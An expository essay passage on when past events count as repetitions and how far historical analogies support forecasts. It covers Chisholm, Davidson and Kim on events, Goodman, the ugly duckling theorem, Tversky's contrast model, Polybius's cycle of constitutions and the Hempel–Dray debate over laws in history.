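# When past events count as repetitions, and how far historical analogies support forecasts

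## What it means for an event to happen again

A historical analogy is an argument from a past event to a present or future one. For example, someone might cite a bank panic of the 1930s or a reactor accident of the 1980s to argue that something similar is happening or will happen. Such arguments usually start from the claim that the same thing has happened again or will happen again. Philosophers have disputed what such a claim can mean, logicians have asked when it supports a conclusion, and forecasting researchers have measured the accuracy of predictions based on past cases.

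In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. In March 2011, reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, melted down after an earthquake and tsunami and also released radioactive material. Someone who said in 2011 that the same accident had happened again would have been easy to understand. But the remark could not be literally true, because an accident in Japan in 2011 cannot be the one that happened in Ukraine in 1986.

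The usual solution is to distinguish two meanings of "accident". The Chernobyl accident is a *token event*, a single dated happening. "Reactor accident" names an *event type*, a kind that can include many token events, and a list of properties determines which ones belong. A property is anything true of an event. Releasing radioactive material is a property of both the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents, while following a tsunami is a property of the Fukushima accident only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) summarizes the contrast: "Individuals exist or occur whereas universals recur", where a universal is something, like a kind or a property, that many individuals can share.

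An engineer who uses Chernobyl to judge a planned reactor treats Chernobyl as the *source case* and a possible accident at the new reactor as the *target case*. Another method is to count past events. If 12 of 400 launches of a class of rocket failed, the *base rate* of failure in that class is 3 per cent. Counting requires distinguishing a new failure from the continuation of an earlier one, which is harder than it looks.

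### Three theories of what recurs

Philosophers disagree over whether the token or the type is basic. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints his side of the main dispute, which was with Roderick Chisholm. Chisholm read "Events and Propositions" at a symposium in May 1970, and Davidson replied with "Events as Particulars". Chisholm responded in 1971 with "States of Affairs Again", and Davidson answered with "Eternal vs. Ephemeral Events".

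Chisholm started from what he called the fact of recurrence, that some things happen more than once, and proposed that the things that recur are states of affairs. Wierenga (1974) goes through the proposal definition by definition in *Three theories of events*. A state of affairs is anything that a person can believe, hope for or wonder about. All states of affairs exist, but only some occur. For example, there being unicorns exists but does not occur. Chisholm's informal test of recurrence is that a state of affairs occurs, then its negation occurs, and then it occurs again. There being a Republican president of the United States meets this test because it occurred for eight years in the 1950s, then its negation occurred, and then it occurred once more.

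Chisholm's definition of an event resolves the Chernobyl puzzle. As Pianesi and Varzi explain in *Events and Event Talk* (2000), he reserved the word "event" for states of affairs that carry no date. The sun's rising is an event, but the sun's rising *this morning* is a proposition, because it and its negation cannot both occur. By the same rule, the accident of April 1986 is a proposition, and the undated event of there being a reactor accident happened again in 2011.

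The theory has trouble counting how often an event occurs, and a base rate depends on that count. Chisholm hoped to do without particular occurrences, so he had to define "occurs exactly *n* times" using little more than negation, conjunction and the phrase "*p* occurs before *q* begins". Wierenga found that the definitions fail because an event can occur in one place while its negation occurs in another. If it rains in Chicago from 8:00 to 9:00 and in Grand Rapids from 8:30 to 9:30, and never anywhere else, it has rained twice, yet the rain was never followed by no rain and then by rain. A place where it never rains creates a worse problem. For something to happen during the first rain, Chisholm's definition requires an event that happens only once, overlaps with it, and never coincides with there not being rain. If it never rains in Tempe, Arizona, then there not being rain occurs all the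 time. Every event coincides with it, so by this definition nothing happens during the first rain, including the rain itself. Wierenga allowed that tying events to places might fix this, but it is hard to say where an event such as there being no unicorns occurs.

Davidson thought that dated particulars were enough to explain how an event can happen again. His example is a man who drops a saucer of mud one night and does it again the next. One account of what "it" refers to relies on the fact that events have parts, which can be separated in time, as in a chess tournament or a war. All the man's droppings of mud then make up one event, with one part on each night, so the same event has literally occurred on two occasions. Davidson thought this account was possible but did not much like it. When one couple marries in May and another in June, nobody thinks that a single event paused and then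 resumed. Davidson had stopped defending the account by 1971.

He preferred a plainer answer, that "the same thing" often just means something similar. If Jones buys a leopard and Smith buys the same thing, there are normally two leopards. If Jones buys his wife a leopard and Smith does the same, the listener needs context to know whether Smith bought one for his own wife or for Jones's. On this view, someone who says "it happened again" is reporting two distinct events that are alike in some respect, which the speaker may not have specified.

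Davidson argued that events are particulars by appealing to inferences that everyone accepts. "The explosion was in the cellar" entails that there was an explosion in the cellar, just as "the explorer was in the cellar" entails that there was an explorer there. If the boiler exploded twice, there were two distinct explosions. Wierenga was only partly persuaded. People also count gaps and holes, but few would conclude that the world contains gaps in addition to teeth. The grammar creates a presumption in favour of particular events but does not prove that they exist.

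This theory has to explain away talk that seems to name one thing occurring many times. Pianesi and Varzi paraphrase "John takes the same walk every evening" as "there is a route along which, every evening, John takes a walk", but they add that it is by no means clear that every such sentence can be paraphrased this way. Davidson granted that "a certain event happened exactly twice" would require a timeless entity if the speaker really has left nothing unsaid, but he suspended judgement on whether anyone understands the sentence that way. Even if someone does, he argued, the inferences about explosions would still require dated entities.

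Jaegwon Kim, writing in the same years, built the type into the token. On his theory an event is an object's having a property at a time, which he wrote as [*x*, *P*, *t*]. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* gives two conditions:

- [*x*, *P*, *t*] exists if and only if *x* has *P* at *t*.
- [*x*, *P*, *t*] is the same event as [*y*, *Q*, *t*′] if and only if *x* = *y*, *P* = *Q* and *t* = *t*′.

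On Kim's account, events at different times are different events, so no event can happen again. The property *P* can recur, at a new time and perhaps in a new object. Kim called *P* the constitutive property and treated it as the generic event. Each case of an object having *P* is a token of that generic event.

It is hard for Kim to say which property of an event is constitutive. Suppose that Sebastian strolls leisurely through Bologna tonight and briskly tomorrow. If the constitutive property *P* is strolling, the same generic event has two tokens, but if *P* is strolling leisurely, it has only one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim's official answer was that the leisurely stroll is a different event that includes the stroll, and his fallback was that being leisurely is merely a property of the stroll. He also suggested that the basic generic events are best picked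 out relative to a theory, as the properties in which the theory states its laws. This is attractive for prediction and works well for colliding bodies, but it works badly for revolutions because nobody has laws for them.

### A definition that all three can accept

Nobody has to settle this dispute in order to use the word "again" with care. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be token events, and let *P* be a property or a list of properties. Then *e*₂ is a *repetition of e₁ in respect of P* when three conditions hold:

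- *e*₁ and *e*₂ are two events and not one.
- *e*₂ starts later than *e*₁.
- Both of them have *P*.

Fukushima repeated Chernobyl in being a reactor accident that released radioactive material, but not in starting during a test. The question "Did it happen again?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies which property the later event must share with the earlier one.

Davidson could accept this definition unchanged, since it refers to two particulars and a predicate true of both. Kim could accept it with the refinement that *P* may be either the constitutive property of both events or a property that the events themselves have, as Brutus's stabbing of Caesar has the property of occurring in Rome. Chisholm would need to translate the two token events with *P* into one state of affairs, there being an event with *P*, which occurs, then its negation occurs, and then it occurs again. But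 he has no deep reason to reject the original wording, because, as Davidson noted, he never denied that dated particulars exist.

The translation is not perfect. By the definition, the rain in Grand Rapids repeats the rain in Chicago even though the two overlap, but by Chisholm's informal test it does not. Still, the definition and the test disagree only in borderline cases like this one. Chisholm chooses a state of affairs, Kim chooses a generic event, and anyone who says that Smith did the same as Jones has some unspoken respect in mind. All of these are choices of *P*, and no theory of what events are will determine which *P* to choose.

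### One event or two

The phrase "two events and not one" is a weak point in the definition. Suppose Anita walks uphill from noon until one o'clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes walking uphill as an activity, which means its parts fit the same description as the whole. Her second half-hour is distinct from her first, starts later, and is also a walking uphill. Taken literally, the definition implies that she repeated herself at half past twelve, when she had only kept walking.

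Davidson wrote that counting goes best with sorts or kinds that supply a principle for it, such as rings of a bell, major wars, eclipses of the moon and performances of the opera *Lulu*. "Climb to the summit" supplies such a principle, but "walking" does not. This suggests a repair, which is to require that *P* include a kind of event with a rule for where one event ends and the next begins. Repetition is then a relation between two whole events of that kind. Continuation is a single event of the kind still going on, perhaps after a break, like a meeting that reconvenes in another room or a play after the interval. Davidson also mentioned a floating dice game, which can spring up again with new players and still be the same game. So a gap or a change of participants does not automatically make two events.

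The rule for counting events affects both how many repetitions there are and how often they had a given outcome. Suppose that dockworkers strike over pay in March, return to work for three weeks of talks, strike again in April when the talks fail, and win their pay rise in May. An official who counts stoppages will record two strikes, the second a repetition of the first, while a historian who counts disputes will record one strike with a pause in it. Neither is mistaken, but the workers won half of their strikes by the official's count and all of them by the historian's. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which rule was used.

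An aftershock repeats the main shock even though the main shock helped to cause it, because the definition does not require the two events to be causally independent. The ground comes to rest between them, so they are two events of the kind "earthquake" rather than one long one. (If the kind is "earthquake sequence", there is only one event so far.) The causal link matters when someone uses the count as evidence. Ten aftershocks in a week are ten earthquakes, but they are weak evidence of how often the region will have an earthquake that no recent one set off.

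Some historians have read the two world wars as one war, lasting from 1914 to 1945 with a long truce in the middle. Davidson's view of scattered events allows this, and war is one of his own examples of an event with gaps. W. V. Quine's theory allows even more. Pianesi and Varzi quote him as counting the content of any portion of space-time as an event, however disconnected. On that theory, the First World War and last night's thunderstorm also make up an event, so the fact that the two world wars make up an event is no evidence that they make up a war. Deciding that requires a rule about when a war ends. If a peace treaty ends a war, Versailles makes them two wars, but if a war lasts until the quarrel behind it is over, a historian can argue that they were one. On the second rule, the fighting of 1939 is not another European war, and a count of such wars has one fewer case. Smaller repetitions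 remain on either reading. The German attack on Poland in 1939 still repeats the attack on Belgium in 1914, in that both were German invasions of a neighbouring country.

Deliberate imitation also differs from repetition. Suppose a man reads about a hijacking for ransom and carries out one of his own. His crime repeats the earlier one in respect of being a hijacking for ransom, and it is also an imitation, because his knowledge of the earlier crime was among its causes. Davidson stressed how often people describe events by their causes, and "imitation" is such a description. "Repetition in respect of *P*" is not, unless *P* itself mentions a cause. Hijackers who have never heard of each other can therefore repeat a crime without imitating it. People who re-enact a medieval battle imitate it in great detail but do not repeat it in respect of being a battle, since no battle takes place. The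 difference can matter a great deal for prediction, because a wave of copied crimes may be better evidence about publicity than about whatever caused the original.

### When every property is shared

The definition allows the list *P* to be any length. As the list grows, fewer events count as repetitions, and at the limit the later event must match the earlier one in every respect. The ancient doctrine of eternal return describes that limit. Ancient writers attribute to Pythagoras the teaching that the same events recur after fixed periods. The Stoics held that fire periodically destroys the universe and that another follows in which everything happens exactly as before.

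Ancient reports differ on whether an event that recurs in the next world would be the same event or a second one. According to Alexander of Aphrodisias, the Stoic Chrysippus taught that the same individuals come back. Origen reports a more cautious version, in which someone indistinguishable from Socrates will marry someone indistinguishable from Xanthippe and face accusers indistinguishable from the old ones.

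No spectator could notice what makes the trial in one cycle distinct from the trial in the next, because the spectators' memories would match as well. Under Kim's identity condition, the trials are different events on Origen's version because the defendants are different men. On Alexander's version the man and the property are the same, so only the time, *t*, can distinguish the trials. Davidson once proposed that events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and effects. That criterion is circular here, because the later trial has different causes only if the events leading up to it are distinct from those of the previous cycle, which is also in question. He gave the criterion up after criticism from Quine, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he came to identify events by their location in space and time, which again leaves only the date to distinguish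 the trials.

If the cycles lie one after another along a line, there are two trials, which differ in date and order. Eudemus of Rhodes, a pupil of Aristotle, argued that if numerically the same things recur, it is plausible to say that the time will be the same too. In that case there is one trial at one time, and nothing has happened twice. Chisholm's informal test seems to fail here. On a closed loop of time, anything that is not permanent is followed by its negation and then by itself, so a single event would pass the test for recurrence.

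An exact return counts as a repetition only if the comparison leaves out dates and order. An event that matched the trial of Socrates in every respect, including its date and its place in the order of events, would be the same trial and not a repetition of it. Someone who calls the Fukushima accident a repetition of Chernobyl leaves out much more, since the two accidents differed in reactor design, cause, country and government.

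## Why similarity between events depends on chosen respects

One way to avoid choosing *P* would be to say that a later event repeats an earlier one when the two are similar enough overall. Fukushima would then repeat Chernobyl because the two accidents are much more alike than most pairs of events, and nobody would have to list the properties that matter. Several philosophers have argued that this cannot work. Their arguments fit together as follows:

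1. Two distinct events never match in every respect, so a repetition can at most be similar to the original.
2. Any two events are similar in some respects and different in others.
3. If every respect counts equally, every pair of events is equally similar.
4. So one pair of events is more similar than another only if some respects count for more.
5. Similarity does not determine which respects count for more.

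If distinct events always differ in some respect, even if only in date, and every pair of events is equally similar, then similarity alone cannot make one event a repetition of another. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but the second is more surprising and needs a proof. Most of the disagreement is about whether anything besides human interests determines which respects count.

### Popper and the puppies

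David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no logic justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. He explained the belief in laws of nature as a habit people form when they repeatedly observe one kind of thing together with another. In *Science*, the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1962) accepted Hume's point about logic but thought his psychology was wrong, partly because Hume had taken the idea of repetition for granted.

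Popper's example comes from a 1933 report in a German journal of dog research. Someone held a lighted cigarette near the noses of some young puppies, who sniffed it once, turned away and would not come back. A few days later, after only that one bad experience, they bounded away, sneezing, at the sight of a cigarette or even a rolled piece of white paper. Hume's theory could explain this only if the puppies had already been through a long series of repetitions, which is implausible because they were so young.

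The rolled paper also shows what Popper meant by a repetition "for" someone. It had the colour and shape of a cigarette but gave off no smoke, yet the puppies reacted as if the first situation had come back. This was a repetition for them because they anticipated the smell, but it need not have been one for a person or a spider.

Popper then argued more generally that the repetitions Hume had in mind are similar, not identical, so they are repetitions only from some point of view, such as a set of expectations or interests. An observer must have a point of view before the first repetition can have any effect, so the point of view cannot simply result from repetitions. If Hume replied that earlier repetitions had produced it, the same problem would arise for those. Popper ended the regress with inborn expectations, such as a newborn baby's unconscious expectation of being fed.

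This argument does less damage to Hume than Popper thought. Hume could accept that animals have some sense of resemblance from birth and still hold that repetition produces most of their particular beliefs. The argument also concerns what affects an observer rather than what the two situations had in common. The paper was white and rolled regardless of how the puppies perceived it, and they were wrong to expect a smell. By the earlier definition, the second encounter repeated the first with respect to the presence of a small white cylinder, but not the presence of smoke.

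Popper began a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Anyone recording past events for later comparison must likewise choose what to record, and that choice limits which repetitions they can later find in the record.

### Goodman on doing the same thing again

Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) lists seven complaints about the use of similarity in philosophy, one of which concerns repeated events. Someone who keeps hitting a tennis ball against a barn door is repeating the same behaviour, though the movements may vary widely between strokes. Two very different performances are performances of the same symphony if both comply with the score. If a man swats a fly and someone tells him to do that again, he may need to ask whether to swat another fly or make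 the same movement.

The score determines which performances count as the same symphony, and people's purposes determine which ordinary actions count as the same. For experiments, according to Goodman, the theory under test determines this. A high degree of similarity is not what groups the events in any of these cases. It takes at least a partial theory to tell whether a second trial was the same experiment, so nobody can repeat an experiment first and look for a theory afterwards. A chemist who repeats Monday's experiment on Tuesday ignores the day of the week but checks the temperature, because her theory gives temperature a role. Historical events have no score, and often no agreed theory, so a historian who says that the crash of 2008 repeated the crash of 1929 has to specify herself which characteristics a repetition must share.

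Goodman made a similar complaint about prediction. He thought people did not need to worry about whether the future will be like the past, because it will be like the past in some way whatever happens. If a scientist plots a few measurements and they fall on a straight line, a new point on that line would be like the old ones, but so would a new point on any of the many curves that also pass through all the old points.

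This kind of likeness rules out little. Suppose a type of machine fails 2, 4 and 6 times in its first three years. The rule 2*n*, where *n* is the year, fits these figures and gives 8 failures in the fourth year. The rule 2*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) fits them equally well whatever number *c* is, because the added part is zero in each of the first three years. In the fourth year it gives 8 + 6*c*, which is 14 if *c* is 1 and can be any number, depending on *c*. A prediction of 8 may well be right, but "the future will be like the past" is not enough to justify it.

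Similarity between pairs of events also does not guarantee that the whole group has anything in common. Goodman's example has three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour is on all three. The same would be true of three economic crises if the first combined bank failures with a currency collapse, the second a currency collapse with a government default, and the third a government default with bank failures. An analyst who collects precedents by adding cases that resemble the ones she already has could end up with this set, even though no kind of trouble occurred in all three crises.

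Goodman compared similarity with motion, which also requires a frame of reference. "The train is moving" is incomplete without a phrase such as "relative to the track." But once someone specifies the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" is unnecessary. "Chernobyl and Fukushima are similar in having released radioactive material" means only that both released radioactive material.

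### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting shared properties does not measure overall similarity if every property counts. Satosi Watanabe proved that the number of shared properties is then the same for every pair of things that differ at all. Chernobyl would share as many properties with a stock-market crash as with Fukushima, although it seems to share more with Fukushima. Watanabe named the ugly duckling theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, by this count, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

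The crash of 1929, the crash of 2008 and the Chernobyl accident are enough to show how the proof works. A predicate is a description that is true or false of each event, such as "was a stock-market crash". Two predicates count as different only if they differ in which of the three events they are true of. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of true and false, all of which have ordinary examples.

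| Predicate | 1929 crash | 2008 crash | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| was a volcanic eruption | no | no | no |
| began before 1945 | yes | no | no |
| began after 2000 | no | yes | no |
| released radioactive material | no | no | yes |
| was a stock-market crash | yes | yes | no |
| began in the twentieth century | yes | no | yes |
| began after 1945 | no | yes | yes |
| began after 1900 | yes | yes | yes |

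The 1929 and 2008 crashes share exactly two of these predicates, "was a stock-market crash" and "began after 1900". The 1929 crash and Chernobyl also share two, "began in the twentieth century" and "began after 1900". The 2008 crash and Chernobyl share two as well, "began after 1945" and "began after 1900".

Any two events share the same number of predicates, if predicates differ only in which events they are true of. With three events, a predicate shared by two of them can be true or false of the third, so each pair shares two predicates. With *n* events, a shared predicate can be true or false of each of the other *n* − 2, so each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. Ten events therefore give 1,024 predicates, of which every pair shares 256. Another 256 are true of the first event in the pair but not the second, and 256 are true of the second but not the first. For any number of events, the shared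 predicates make up a third of those true of at least one event in the pair.

Ben Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) gives a version of the proof that uses logical relations between descriptions, so the result does not depend on treating predicates as mere lists of events. Suppose that the only basic predicates are "financial" and "twentieth-century". An event can then be both, only financial, only twentieth-century, or neither. Any selection from these four complete descriptions makes a predicate, so there are 16 predicates. The 1929 crash is both financial and twentieth-century, the 2008 crash is only financial, and Chernobyl is only twentieth-century. Each pair of these events shares 4 of the 16 predicates, because a shared predicate must include both events' descriptions and may include or omit each of the other two.

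Hardly anyone accepts that the two crashes are no more alike than a crash and a reactor accident. The most doubtful assumption in the argument is that all predicates count equally. Suppose "was a stock-market crash" counts for 5 in the table and every other predicate counts for 1. The two crashes then score 6, and the other pairs score 2. If "began in the twentieth century" counts for 5 instead, the 1929 crash and Chernobyl score 6, and the two crashes score 2. The proof gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

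Counting only simple predicates, and ignoring those built out of them, does not settle how alike two events are, because what looks simple depends on the vocabulary. With "financial" and "twentieth-century" as the simple predicates, the 2008 crash and Chernobyl are the least alike of the three pairs, since they differ on both. Another language might have a word "matched" for events that are both financial and twentieth-century, or neither. The 1929 crash is matched, while the 2008 crash and Chernobyl are unmatched. With "financial" and "matched" as the simple predicates, the 2008 crash and Chernobyl differ only on "financial", and the 1929 crash and Chernobyl are the pair that differs on both. "Matched" sounds contrived in English, but its users could say the same of "twentieth-century", which they would have to define as "both financial and matched, or neither". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological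 Relativity*, brought the ugly duckling and Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word with a date in its definition, under one general theorem.

### Tversky's contrast model

Goodman considered counting important properties more heavily when judging similarity, but objected that importance changes with context. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about the bags' destinations and owners. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when.

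The psychologist Amos Tversky made room for this kind of variation in his contrast model of 1977. A comparison begins with a list of features for each thing. Let *T* be the features of the target case and *S* those of the source case, and let *f* measure how much weight a set of features has. Then:

similarity of target to source = θ *f*(shared features) − α *f*(features only in *T*) − β *f*(features only in *S*)

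The weights θ, α and β are zero or greater. θ determines how much shared features raise the score, α how much features found only in the target lower it, and β how much features found only in the source lower it.

Suppose a government faces a banking crisis and describes it by four features: depositors are withdrawing their money, property prices have fallen, the banks have borrowed abroad, and the exchange rate is fixed. Past crisis X shares two of these features, lacks the other two, and has one feature the present crisis lacks. Past crisis Y shares three and lacks one, but has four extra features, including a war and a coup. Suppose also that every feature has a weight of 1 and that θ is 1.

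| Setting | X | Y | More similar source |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, β = 0 | 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 − 0.5 − 0 = 2.5 | Y |
| α = 0, β = 1 | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 0 − 4 = −1 | X |

Both rows use the same facts about the three crises. In general, X scores 2 − 2α − β and Y scores 3 − α − 4β, so Y is more similar whenever β is less than (1 + α)/3. An adviser who thinks the war and the coup made no difference to the banks has a reason to set β low and choose Y, while one who thinks they caused the crisis has a reason to set β high and choose X. If an adviser reports only that Y is the closest precedent, nobody can see which weights produced that result.

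In experiments, people typically judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. This is awkward for an older theory that treats things as points in a space and similarity as closeness, because distance is the same in both directions. The contrast model can also account for this result if the features of the thing people ask about count for more than those of the thing they compare it with, and if China has more distinctive features. Likewise, a small bank panic might seem much more like the crash of 1929 than the crash seems like the panic.

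Tversky also found that a feature tends to have little effect on how similar things seem when everything on the list shares it. Being European makes little difference when people compare only European countries, but it matters more once the list includes a country from another continent. Similarly, adding Chernobyl to a list of financial crises could make the crises seem more alike. The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner later argued that people may even select the respects in which they compare things while comparing them. If so, the weight given to each feature may have to vary from one comparison to the next.

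These findings support Goodman's claim that similarity depends on context, but they weaken his case for treating it as too unstable to be useful. Once someone states the features, their weights, and the values of θ, α and β, anyone else can calculate the same score. But the model was built to describe how people judge similarity, and weights that reproduce those judgements perfectly could still lead a forecaster to the wrong precedent.

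Some similarities are also a matter of closeness, which a list of shared features can miss. If a catalogue calls earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more "major", those of magnitude 7.0 and 8.5 share the label, while those of 6.9 and 7.0 do not. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gives each respect, such as colour or time, its own space with its own distances, and lets the context determine which spaces matter. This partly answers Goodman's complaint that "similar" is redundant, because "close in magnitude" means more than "both major". But someone still has to choose the respect and how to measure distance in it. Goodman asked whether middle C is more like the D next to it or the C an octave higher, which is further away in pitch but is the same note of the scale. Similarly, an influenza outbreak in January is closer in time to one in the previous July than to one in the previous January, but a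 doctor interested in winter infections would compare the two January outbreaks.

### Natural kinds and natural properties

Perhaps some properties by nature carry more weight than others. Quine (1969) noted that people expect the next emerald to be green, and he explained this intuitively by saying that green emeralds are similar and form a kind. He called the sense of similarity basic to thought and language but thought the general notion had dubious scientific standing.

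Quine nevertheless had an explanation for why the human sense of similarity works as well as it does. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he calls this sense part of humanity's animal endowment. He says it is presumably a product of natural selection, in so far as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed. In his account, people revise how they sort things into kinds as they grow up, and science eventually replaces their immediate sense of similarity with one based on scientific hypotheses.

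This answers Popper's question about where the first point of view comes from, and it gives people some reason to trust their first impressions of food and animals. It gives them much less reason to trust the impression that two financial crises are alike. Natural selection could not have adapted anyone's sense of similarity to banking systems, and economists have no settled hypotheses to replace that sense, whereas chemists do for liquids.

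David Lewis, whom Blumson quotes, agreed in 1983 that properties in the widest sense are too abundant to explain resemblance, since any two things share infinitely many of them. He proposed that a small minority of properties are natural, and that real resemblance consists in sharing these. Physics has a short list of candidates, including mass and charge. If Lewis was right, sharing the property "was a stock-market crash" could make two events more similar than sharing "began after 1900", regardless of anyone's interests.

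Blumson raises two difficulties for views of this kind. First, large everyday things do not usually resemble each other in the properties on the physicists' list. Nobody compares the crashes of 1929 and 2008 by their electric charge. Second, removing properties often fails to avoid Watanabe's result. If only predicates that are true of something correspond to properties, the first row of the table is removed, but each pair of events still shares two properties. If only the most specific of these predicates do, just the three rows with a single "yes" remain, and each pair shares none. Either way, every pair is still equally similar. Blumson argues that David Armstrong's theory, which rejects negative and disjunctive properties but accepts conjunctive ones, has the same problem, because it implies that each thing has at most one property. Looking for words like "not" does not identify the negative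 properties either, since "foreign" and "local" are each the negation of the other.

Blumson's solution is to keep the abundant properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. This avoids Watanabe's conclusion, since the proof no longer applies when the weights are unequal. Natural properties may well exist, and if they do, they are a reason to reject the claim that only human interests determine which respects count. But the solution is less help to an analyst choosing between past crises X and Y, because nobody has a way to measure whether "the banks had borrowed abroad" is more natural than "there had been a coup", let alone by how much.

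### What a choice of properties leaves open

If repetition depends on which properties we choose to compare, two people can disagree about whether Fukushima repeated Chernobyl and both be right, as long as they have different properties in mind. Counting all the properties the accidents share would not show that either person was wrong.

Once the property *P* is chosen, whether two events share it can be a plain fact, so having to choose *P* does not by itself make repetition subjective. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released radioactive material and the crash of 1929 did not, whatever anyone's interests or point of view. The answer is less clear when *P* is vague, as "was a severe crisis" is. People can often make it clearer by setting a threshold, such as a 10 per cent fall in national income, but they have to choose that threshold too.

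Some choices of *P* can be better than others for a given purpose. Goodman imagined three glasses, the first containing water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two liquids are both colourless, but a thirsty person has reason to group the first with the third. Goodman used the example to show that circumstances alter similarities. The person's thirst explains why she is asking what is safe to drink, but it does not determine which liquids are safe. Composition is a better guide than colour here because of what acid does to the human body, which she could not learn from the resemblances among the three glasses.

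## How finely events are described, and whether history repeats

Napoleon, a Corsican by birth, invaded Russia in June 1812, and Hitler, an Austrian by birth, invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Neither prepared for a long winter campaign, and both of their empires fell within a few years. Some people cite the two invasions to show that history repeats itself. Others reply that every event is unique, and that these two differed in that only the 1941 invasion used tanks.

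"History repeats itself" and "every event is unique" can both be true. Some later events can share a property with earlier ones even if each event also has a property that no other event has. The two claims describe events at different *grains*, or levels of detail. A finer-grained description specifies more properties, so fewer events count as repetitions under it.

It is also too easy to show that history repeats, or that it never does. Watanabe's proof implies that any two events share some properties, and a date and place are usually enough to make an event unique. It is harder to find a level of detail in between, where a description fits several events but still rules something out.

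### Polybius and the cycle of constitutions

In the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius claimed that forms of government follow one another in a fixed order. The translated extract *Polybius Book 6.2-11, 43-57* begins the order with the rule of the strongest man. His rule becomes kingship when his subjects obey him out of approval instead of fear. Kingship decays into tyranny, which aristocracy replaces. Aristocracy then decays into oligarchy, and democracy replaces oligarchy but decays into mob rule. The mob eventually finds a master, and the cycle starts again.

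Most of the changes happen because people forget. The first kings lived much like their subjects, but their heirs inherited power and plenty and came to think they should deny themselves nothing. The bravest nobles overthrew them and governed well, until the nobles' children, who had never known misfortune, became greedy. After removing these oligarchs, the people remembered what kings had done and how the oligarchs had just failed them, so they trusted only themselves. Democracy then lasted until the founders' grandchildren took freedom for granted.

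Polybius identifies a form of government by how many people rule and whether they rule lawfully and by consent or by force and for their own benefit. He leaves out the state's size, wealth and neighbours, as well as the timing of changes. He says that someone who understands the cycle may misjudge how long a change will take but will seldom be wrong about which form comes next.

Even when the types are this broad, they are hard to count. Polybius lists six forms of government, but his sequence has seven stages, because the rule of the strongest comes before kingship and tyranny comes after it. Tyranny repeats the first stage if the type is "one man rules by force", but it is something new if the type also specifies which stage came before.

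Polybius also excluded Athens and Thebes because they had not grown by a normal process. His reasons were that both cities rose suddenly, did not flourish for long and then collapsed. If a state can be excluded for failing to follow the expected course, no state can count against the theory. A doctor studying old age might also exclude patients who died in accidents, but the doctor can usually recognise an accident without knowing how long the patient lived.

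Polybius thought Rome combined kingship, aristocracy and democracy, so it did not clearly belong to any one stage of his cycle. He first wrote that Rome's future was hard to foretell because people knew too little about its past public and private life, but later that his method worked better for Rome than for any other state. *Polybius on the Roman Constitution* discusses the scholar Zancan's objection that a closed circle leaves no logical room for decline, since the original form always comes back.

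G. W. Trompf's *The Idea of Historical Recurrence in Western Thought* (1979) traces many later claims of this sort. Some writers described cycles, while others described fluctuations, re-enactments or revivals. Others held only that human nature stays the same, so similar events can recur at any time and in any order. Machiavelli thought that states alternate between order and disorder. His claim is much less likely to be wrong than Polybius's, because if every state is either orderly or disorderly, only disorder can follow a period of order. Polybius distinguished six forms of government and specified which of the other five would follow each one.

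### Whether history needs laws

In an 1894 address at Strasbourg, the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband defended the historian's interest in unique events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband*, he distinguished *nomothetic* sciences, which look for general laws, from *idiographic* sciences, which describe a particular thing in its individuality. The same object can be studied either way, depending on what the researcher wants to know. A seismologist might use the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 to test a general claim about how buildings collapse, while a historian might want to know what it did to Lisbon.

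This does not show that historians can do without general knowledge, or that past events are no guide to later ones. Windelband accepted that the idiographic sciences depend on causal knowledge from the nomothetic ones. But he also thought that historians choose facts partly by what people value, so their accounts may leave out facts needed to compare cases. For example, a historian who wrote about the Lisbon earthquake because of its effect on European philosophy may have had no reason to record the thickness of the walls.

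The philosopher Carl Hempel went further in 1942 and argued that general laws have much the same function in history as in the natural sciences. The philosopher William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), quotes his definition. To explain why an event of kind *E* happened, one needs:

- statements that events of kinds *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ happened at certain times and places; and
- general laws which, together with those statements, logically imply that an event of kind *E* happened.

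Hempel held that historians explain an event of kind *E* by citing earlier conditions and general laws from which it follows, and that evidence must support both. The explanation accounts for the event only as an *E*, so it does not matter that the event was unique in other ways. Historians seldom mention any laws, and Hempel thought this was because the laws are either too familiar to need stating or too difficult to state precisely. In the second case the historian has only an "explanation sketch", which further research should fill in.

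Dray disagreed. His example was the statement that Louis XIV died unpopular because he pursued policies that harmed France. A defender of Hempel might say that this explanation relies on the law that rulers who ignore their subjects' interests become unpopular. But a historian could know of a harmful ruler who stayed popular, therefore reject the law, and still be right about Louis.

The defender could then make the law more general. In *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, the second chapter of the book, Dray describes how Hempel does this to explain why drought and sandstorms drove farmers from the Dust Bowl to California. No historian would accept that farmers always leave dry land when they can reach wetter land. Hempel's law was that populations tend to migrate to regions with better living conditions. This is easier to accept because it is hard to imagine what would refute it.

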